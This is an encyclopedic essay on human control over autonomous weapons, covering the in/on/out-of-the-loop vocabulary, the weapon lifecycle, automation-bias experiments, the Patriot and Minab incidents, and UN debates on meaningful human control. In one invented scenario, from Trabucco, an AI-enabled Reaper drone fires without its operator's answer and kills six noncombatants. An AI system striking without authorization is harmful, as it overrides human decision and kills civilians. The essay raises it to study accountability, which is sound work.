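# Human control over AI weapons beyond the loop: design, lifecycle and institutional control

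## Loop positions and the stages of a weapon's life

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. Some weapons that fit this description, or come close to it, are decades old, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. Others are recent drones that use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize vehicles. Since about 2012, governments, armed forces, lawyers and campaign groups have debated what part people must keep in the use of such weapons. Much of that debate relies on three phrases for a human operator's position while the weapon is working: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The loop is the cycle of decisions from finding a target to striking it.

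People also decide much of what a weapon does long before anyone launches it. They choose which targets it should seek, which images to train it on, how many mistakes to tolerate in tests and where commanders may send it. Critics of the loop phrases want any account of human control to include those decisions.

### Three positions for the operator

The best-known definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

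A human is in the loop when the system acts only after a person approves each action. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan helped to find targets, but a person, often on the other side of the world, decided whether to fire.

A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on its own, and the crew has seconds to override it.

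A human is out of the loop when the system, once activated, acts with no person able or expected to intervene. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is an example. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The Harpy detects enemy radar signals and destroys their source. Its classification is disputed. Human Rights Watch held in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and counted the Harpy among their precursors. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) judged it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A newer candidate is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and strike a target with no operator involved, even where jamming has cut the radio link.

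The military used this vocabulary before campaigners did. In a planning document that Human Rights Watch quoted, the US Air Force predicted that increasingly "humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The Air Force largely wanted this change. Human Rights Watch used the same terms to sort weapons by how worried people should be about them, and the terms caught on. Within a year, *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) discussed the group's position in a legal journal.

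The Pentagon has its own official categories. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once an operator has activated it. These categories match the loop positions only roughly. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's "autonomous" class includes the supervised weapons, so it covers two loop positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equated "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop" and included fire-and-forget missiles, which make their own way to a target that a person has chosen.

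Hardware alone does not determine the operator's position either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

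### The law of attack and two standards for the human role

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs an attack whatever loop position the operator holds. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, aim only at military objectives, and use only weapons they can direct at a specific military objective. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions in attack, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take constant care to spare civilians.

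None of these rules specifies how closely a person must supervise a weapon. Campaigners and the Pentagon have each offered a competing phrase to describe the supervision required.

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the term to Article 36, a British organization named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. The term appeared as the issue was gaining diplomatic attention. A coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on these weapons the following May. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for the delegates at both meetings. States later moved the subject to a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE),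 which meets in Geneva.

The meaning of "meaningful human control" was at first left open, partly on purpose. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, then managing partner of Article 36, tried to give diplomats something more definite in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They began from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. That person is still formally in the loop, so on this premise being in the loop does not guarantee substantive control.

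From there Roff and Moyes listed what control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Several of these depend on people other than the operator. Designers determine how predictable a weapon is, and commanders and courts hold people to account after its use. Roff and Moyes therefore wanted mechanisms of control before, during and after the use of force, and did not think control at one stage could replace control at another. In their view, a person must exercise legal judgment over each individual attack at the tactical level, and a general order from a higher headquarters is not enough. They conceded that nobody has settled in practical terms where one "attack"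 ends and the next begins.

Many governments have adopted the phrase, including 42 states that backed it in a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. They do not all mean the same thing by it. UN negotiators have used a compromise wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the first edition of its directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. The department kept this wording when it revised the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but it has never formally defined "appropriate". The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the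 vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, so the phrase does not promise a human in the loop, though it is easily read that way. But a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The text of the 2023 directive fits the first reading much better, since it contains a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. That edition was already due for replacement by then, because in the White House's *National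 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Donald Trump had given the Secretary of War 90 days to update it.

### One munition from first decision to review

An invented example shows where these people are involved. Suppose an army keeps losing aircraft to mobile missile launchers, and the enemy jams the radio links of any drone sent to find them. The government makes a political decision to pay for a loitering munition that can find launchers by itself. Officers and officials then write the requirements: how far it must fly, how long it must circle, which kinds of vehicle it should attack, and how often it may mistake something else for one of them.

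Engineers at the manufacturer collect data, mostly aerial pictures of launchers, along with pictures of things that resemble launchers, such as fuel trucks and cranes. Someone labels each picture. The engineers use the collection to train the recognition software, and they choose how closely an object must match before the munition may treat it as a launcher. The weapon now has a target profile, the set of sensed features that it treats as a target. If the collection contained few cranes, some cranes may well fit the profile.

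Next, the army tests the munition by flying it over a range, in rain and under jamming, with decoys on the ground, and somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. Before the state adopts the weapon, military lawyers carry out a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review should start at the design stage and continue through development, as Human Rights Watch urged in 2012. At the fielding stage, senior officials approve the munition for service, and units receive it with manuals and training courses.

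Once a war begins, commanders issue rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom their forces may use the weapon. For a particular mission they add deployment limits on area, duration, target type or number of engagements, such as one launcher in a given valley within the next 40 minutes. An operator reads an intelligence report that puts two launchers in the valley and no civilian traffic, then activates the munition by launching it. The attack comes some minutes later, when the munition detects a vehicle that fits its profile and dives. In the review after use, staff examine whatever the munition transmitted, along with images of the wreck. If the vehicle was a crane rather than a launcher, investigators ask who made which mistake, and the army may discipline someone, tighten the limits, have the engineers collect more images or withdraw the weapon.

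These eleven stages, from the political decision to the review, form the weapon's lifecycle. Real programs don't always follow them in order. Engineers retrain software after fielding, for instance, which should send a weapon back to testing. Scholars and military bodies have also drawn up formal models that divide the stages differently. Armed forces are familiar with the idea that control has a place at every stage. The Pentagon applies its directive to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of these weapons, and it requires senior officials to approve many of them before formal development and again before fielding.

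The loop terms describe two of the eleven stages, activation and attack. More exactly, they describe the point of use, the period between activating a system and its effect. The same munition could be used with the human in any of the three positions. If it sends the operator a picture of the vehicle and waits for approval, the human is in the loop. If it reports its target and dives unless the operator calls it off within ten seconds, the human is on the loop. If jamming has cut the link and it dives anyway, the human is out of the loop. The requirements, the pictures, the tests, the legal review and the commander's limits could be identical in all three cases. They could also differ greatly between two munitions whose operators hold the same position.

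The objection to the loop vocabulary is that it classifies only the relation between an operator and a weapon at the point of use. The vocabulary has no term for the engineer who left out the cranes, or for the commander who chose the valley and the 40 minutes.

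## Why an operator's position is a poor measure of control

Critics deny that an operator's position gives even a rough idea of how much control people have over a weapon. If it did, the loop terms could be useful despite leaving out the engineer and the commander. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop assessing AI by the operator's position. The critics make four claims, which are not equally strong: a person who approves every strike may control very little, people can keep tight control of a weapon that nobody supervises, each label covers very different systems, and the labels draw attention to the operator when something goes wrong.

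### What an approval depends on

A person in the loop can refuse any strike, but how well they can use that power depends on what the screen shows, how certain the information looks and how long they have to decide. Other people largely determine these conditions in advance.

The problem is clearest when an operator has little time to decide. DiNapoli gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, so a human is formally in the loop. But a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorize the weapon, at close to the limit of how fast people can react. DiNapoli objects that the "in the loop" label sets no minimum standard and applies whether the operator is awake or asleep. This is an exaggeration, since a sleeping operator can't approve a target, but the label does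 apply to the operator Roff and Moyes described, who presses a button without comprehension.

A subtler problem is that an operator's control depends on the information they receive. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) discusses CODE, a US project on groups of drones that work together under one person. That person draws a box for the drones to search, confirms each target they find and accepts the plan of attack, and so appears to have control at all three steps. Davidovic describes how developers test such a system with trained operators before it is fielded. When the results are not accurate enough, they often change the display or the training until operators give the right answer. Suppose operators keep rejecting correct identifications whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers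 remove the distracting detail, the operators start to agree with the software, and accuracy goes up.

This is a thought experiment, and removing misleading detail is often good design. But it can cause problems when conditions in the field differ from the tests. If the next bus is real, the operator may no longer have the detail that would have prompted a refusal.

The more familiar worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep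 their first answer or switch.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with middling familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Middling familiarity therefore seems to produce the most reliance. Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

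*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up with participants closer to real operators. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task and were compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated by the study's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

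Both groups also failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure deserves less weight because it could reflect distrust of the AI or confidence in one's first answer. The experiment also cannot establish that military training explains the cadets' better record, and no lives depended on the answers.

The more useful result for the critics' case is that the researchers' description of the adviser affected how often cadets switched. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random in both conditions. The cadets were sensible to put more trust in a tested system, but their behaviour means that whoever writes the description affects how often the operator gives way, and the operator usually cannot check that description.

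Evidence from other fields also suggests that trained people do not simply obey machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and when similar studies did find the bias, it was much weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

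Even a careful operator with no automation bias can approve the wrong target if the information is wrong. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed many children. According to Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible and attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The weapon was apparently a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that people have chosen.

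The agency's data labeled the site as military, although satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from US officials cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The report also says that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, their targeting software, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

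Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that officers should have checked old data against newer imagery, and they appear not to have done so adequately in the rush of the campaign's first days. Without that comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* observed. Another person reviewing the same file would probably have approved the strike too. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting that September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

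### Weapons that nobody supervises

A weapon with no supervisor can still be under human control. Once Israel's Harpy is flying, humans are out of the loop, but its users choose the area before launch, and its designers built it to attack only radars. A truck with no radar is in danger only if it is parked too close to a radar.

Aegis, the air-defense system on many US warships, can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once. The commander chooses settings, which the Navy calls doctrines, that determine how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat, and can vary them depending on where the ship is sailing. Davidovic thinks these settings let the ship carry out the commander's intentions without the commander having to make every decision. Davidovic also doubts that choosing a single target differs morally from marking out an area and defining the targets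 within it, provided the information is equally good.

That proviso matters a great deal, because a commander who draws a box has to predict what will be in it when the weapon arrives, and the Harpy cannot assess whether civilians are standing beside the radar. The critics show only that an unsupervised, "out of the loop" weapon isn't necessarily uncontrolled. Whether this kind of control is enough for a lawful or decent attack is a separate and harder question.

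### One label for very different systems

A munition like the Harpy that hunted enemy soldiers instead of radars would also be labelled "human out of the loop", although mistakes about people are much easier to make and far worse. The other labels are just as broad. DiNapoli cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that people play in automated decisions. People who correct the system's errors count as humans in the loop, but so do people who slow it down, take the blame or serve as a "warm body" whose job the employer wants to preserve.

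A single system can also have several labels, depending on which tasks someone includes in the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. The US Air Force is developing drones to fly beside crewed fighters, whose pilots will give them general instructions. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's former secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The former judge James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine.

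Part of this complaint applies to every short classification. "Vehicle", for example, covers both bicycles and tanks but is still a useful word. The shifting boundary is more serious, because a government that can redraw the loop can promise to keep a human in it without giving anything up. A stricter definition can fix that. If "in the loop" means that a person must approve each particular attack, Baker's programmer no longer qualifies. But the term would still cover very different situations, such as a person who has ten minutes and live video, and a person who has two seconds and an icon.

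### Where people look after a failure

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco opens an article for West Point's Modern War Institute with an invented incident. An AI-enabled Reaper drone identifies enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operator a request to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control.

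Trabucco thinks that whether the operator was in or on the loop is the wrong question. Even a correct answer could miss what control was exercised by the developers, who set the boundaries of the drone's behavior, and by the campaign planner, who brought it into the area and authorized it to strike in remote places. It could also miss who built a weapon that could fire while its request was still unanswered, who decided how close to houses a "remote" area could be, and who judged fifteen seconds to be long enough. The influence of the display could be missed too. Trabucco adds that an operator may respond differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, though the odds are the same.

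Investigators sometimes blame the operator too early. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli uses the case to argue against the loop vocabulary. The case shows that people tend to blame operators, but not that the loop terms cause this, and the tendency would probably persist without them.

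The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a better test, because official bodies traced their causes in detail. Patriot is a US Army ground-based system that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, as *MIT Technology Review* described it, show the crew the conclusions as icons on a screen. In the early hours of March 23, local time, a crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Patriot crew had made the decision to fire, so a human was in the loop.

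The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes, followed the causes much further back:

- **Classification rules.** The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile drew on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending toward its airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
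- **Rules of engagement.** The rules for self-defense were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- **Doctrine and training.** The Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
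- **Missing equipment.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- **The aircraft and its route.** The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries could fire.

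On April 2, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also judged Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for the war. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers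 had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

These inquiries are partial evidence against the critics. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. So investigators can look beyond the operator when they have the time, the access and the will. Public argument still often starts with the operator. Air Force Times reported that a central question after the Minab strike was whether a human had verified the target. That was worth asking, but a "yes" would not have explained why the analyst's note from 2019 never reached the people who needed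 it.

### How much of the critique survives

The loop terms are useful for drawing a firm line because they are short and an inspector can often check whether a weapon can fire without a signal from its operator. In 2024, for example, the White House barred federal agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A rule about requirements, training data and test standards would be much longer and harder to verify.

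The people who popularized the loop terms did not offer them as a full theory of control. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a weapon whose supervisor has very limited oversight belongs in the out-of-the-loop class, which is close to the critics' point. DiNapoli concedes that the terms are intuitively appealing and may describe a single, isolated decision well enough.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that a person should make the lethal decision in close ground combat, with AI only informing it, because people can weigh intent and context in ways that software cannot. He holds this view despite a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos authorized them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were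 wounded. The story supports critics of operator control more on accuracy, since an experienced officer approved a mistake when every input agreed. It is better evidence for keeping an operator on grounds of responsibility, because Ramos immediately told a commander that the decision had been his.

The Defense Science Board also concluded that Patriot needed more operator involvement and control, and that this would require changes to software, displays and training. Even putting a person in charge does not guarantee that friendly fire will be avoided. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down three American F-15Es while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, although US Central Command had not confirmed it.

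These points are a good reason to keep the loop terms, but only for recording an operator's position at the point of use. They remain a poor measure of how much control people have. The claim about approvals is the strongest. It rests only on the fact that operators do not collect the information they use or choose how long they have to decide, so it holds even though automation bias looks modest among trained people. The claim about blame is the weakest, because people blame operators with or without the loop terms. But the Patriot inquiries show how little the label explains. Someone who knew only that a human was in the loop when the Tornado was hit would not know about the broad classification criteria, the missing codes or the communications equipment that had not yet arrived.

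## Accounts that spread control across the lifecycle

The people who wrote Patriot's classification criteria and those who scheduled the shipment of the battery's communications equipment all had some control over what happened to the Tornado. Several accounts of human control include such people. These accounts can be compared by asking who exercises control, at which stage, by what act, and what would count as its absence. The last question is the hardest to answer. Every weapon has had designers and commanders, so an account with no test for missing control cannot rule out any weapon.

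### The diplomats' diagram

In April 2018 the GGE's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, showed delegates a diagram of the stages at which people deal with a weapon. It had four phases and became known as the "sunrise" diagram. Some delegations soon wanted more phases, and Britain proposed one for national policy, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By the end of August there were six "touch points", which the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) numbers from zero:

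0. political decisions before work on the weapon begins
1. research and development
2. tests of the weapon and its certification
3. fielding, including the training of users and the chain of command
4. use of the weapon, including any power to abort an attack
5. review of the results afterwards

A summary attached to the report describes what people do at these points. Developers write the algorithms and should design the weapon so that an operator can intervene later. Lawyers review whether forces could use it lawfully. At deployment, people set the mission and decide when and where to use force. Operators then activate the weapon and monitor it. Afterwards, somebody has to establish who is accountable, which might require the weapon to record its actions.

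Some delegations preferred this approach to a "silver bullet" such as the human in the loop. The summary adds that spreading control over several points does not weaken responsibility, because accountability applies at every point. It does not explain how to divide accountability when, say, poor testing and a careless launch both contribute to a death.

The diagram also sets no minimum for any stage. Delegates discussed, for example, an anti-tank artillery system whose warhead contains two munitions. Each scans an area 200 meters across with heat and radar sensors, attacks a target if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. People choose the target area, but nobody can abort the attack once the warhead has released the munitions, so part of the "use and abort" stage is missing. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The diagram offers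 no way to tell whether the missing control matters.

A principle that the group added in 2019 comes closer to a test for control. States adopted it that November along with ten others, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under this principle, people and machines may interact in various forms and at various stages of the life cycle, and this interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. So control is missing if people's combined contributions are not enough to make the use lawful.

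The principle does not specify which stage the contribution must come from. A government that relies on testing and geographic limits can accept it, and so can one that wants an operator to approve every attack. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, which favors wording this broad. Australia, one of the governments that leaned toward the earlier stages, described a "system of control" that builds up through design, development, training and use, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*.

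### Design as a condition for control in use

Researchers had been arguing for some years that design belongs in the definition of control. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from weapons that armed forces already use with little controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and a pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who selected it. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people control the weapon in both cases, though no single person may have all the information.

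They therefore rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on these weapons. In 2014 ICRAC had asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a rock can't be called back once it is thrown.

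Their own definition requires three things. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. And other people must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained the operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use. As an example of missing control, they describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The design requirement addresses a different danger, a weapon that is lawful when it works properly but attacks many wrong targets when it malfunctions.

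This account makes designers responsible for control, but mainly for enabling someone else to exercise it. A well-tested weapon would still fail the account's standard if its operator were the person watching the light bulb. The account is weaker on divided knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre let operators rely on other people's decisions, provided they do not trust them blindly, and hold each person accountable for their own part. But the analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school and the officers who later planned the strike each had only some of the relevant information, and accountability for each part did not bring that information together.

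iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, treats design and use more evenly. In its view control consists of situational understanding and options for intervention, and people need both in the design of the system and in its use. "Control by design" means, for instance, that engineers give the operator a view of the surroundings and a way to stop the weapon. "Control in use" means that somebody in the field watches that view and has the time and authority to act on it. Control is absent if either half is missing: an abort button is useless to an operator who isn't watching, and a watchful operator can do nothing without a button.

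How much control people need depends on the situation, even for the same technical function. In iPRAW's example, a counterattack on the source of enemy fire requires someone to understand what is at that source and make a legal judgment before using force. ICRAC welcomed the distinction between design and use in March 2019, but maintained that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of use.

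### Control in every layer, and over every attack

Roff and Moyes also combine early and late control, but they are much more definite about what must happen late. They divide control into three layers, named in Latin for the periods before, during and after war. In the *ante bellum* layer, designers, buyers and trainers make the weapon predictable and give guidance on where forces may use it. They should design it for "the practical user" rather than an ideal user in a laboratory. In the *in bello* layer, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place and time against the risk of unwanted outcomes. The *post bellum* layer consists of holding people accountable when the other two have failed.

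By their standard, human control is missing if a weapon moves from one attack to the next without a human order, or if nobody makes a legal judgment about each attack.

Their reason comes from Article 57, which they read as requiring people to take precautions for each attack. If a government described a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval would satisfy the rule, even though the commander who gave it would know almost nothing about any particular strike. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent the word "attack" from being stretched in this way. That is a good use for the requirement, but because what counts as one attack is unsettled, it is hard to say when the word has been stretched too far.

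After a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff complained in *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that many people had mistaken meaningful human control for physical control. Roff takes it to mean the processes and rules by which people govern the conduct of war, and considers "the loop" an unhelpful idea. Roff describes an imaginary combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses the threats there, selects a munition, attacks and flies home, and thinks it could be completely permissible under this standard. The aircraft would also meet the 2016 version if the whole flight counted as one attack and a commander had judged it in advance, but it would fail if each threat it engages counted as a separate attack.

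### Developers, commanders and operators

Trabucco, whose drone scenario appeared in the previous section, gives the most detailed recent account of who does what. Trabucco's three articles for *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College, cover developers, commanders and operators in turn. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, summarizes the series and describes control as a chain of "embedded" judgments, meaning human decisions that shape the weapon's behavior at each stage of its life.

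Developers choose the learning technique and training data and design the operator's display. Trabucco warns that if lawyers take no part at this stage, engineers end up deciding IHL questions as though they were technical ones. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit its area, targets and time. They also oversee software updates, and may need to arrange a new legal review if an update changes the weapon substantially. Operators observe the weapon, guide it by authorizing adjustments, and terminate an engagement that is going wrong. Trabucco regards them as the final safeguard but thinks that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups, because they tire, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it.

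In the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, Trabucco had already proposed that real control must affect the system's behavior. This test excludes accountability after an attack, which Roff and Moyes count as a full layer of control and Trabucco considers vital but separate. Trabucco also objects to requiring a positive human action before each engagement, since that would give up the speed armed forces want from autonomy.

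However, the test excludes too little. An engineer chose the pressure that sets off an ordinary landmine and a commander chose the field, so human judgment has clearly shaped the mine's behavior, yet it will kill a child as readily as a soldier. To object to the mine, a critic must argue that these judgments were not good enough, but a list of the points where people make judgments provides no standard for that. Trabucco appears to recognize the gap. The Modern War Institute article denies both that control exists at one stage more than the others and that all the stages together constitute it. The later summary calls on states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when, which would at least expose weak points to criticism.

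### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed a standard that applies to the whole chain. They borrowed it from the debate about free will, in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In their view, responsibility depends on "guidance control", which means that the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that the mechanism is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turned these two requirements into design conditions for autonomous systems.

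The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment, however many layers of software lie between those people and the effect. The *tracing* condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. They must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but the philosophers do not claim that they are sufficient.

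The loitering munition from the first section shows how the conditions work. The army has sent it into a valley for 40 minutes to find a missile launcher, and its engineers trained it on too few pictures of cranes. Suppose the munition dives on a crane in a quarry there. The commander had a strong reason to spare the crane and its driver, but it made no difference to what the munition did, so tracking fails. Requiring an operator to approve the strike might not have helped, because if the screen showed only an icon for "launcher", the operator would have repeated the munition's mistake.

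Suppose the engineers retrain the munition with pictures of cranes so that it avoids them. It then finds a real launcher with a family car parked beside it. The munition cannot detect the family, so tracking fails again. The commander could have prevented this by sending the munition only to places where civilians could not be. The system being assessed includes the procedures around the weapon, so a limit on area can supply some of the responsiveness that the software lacks.

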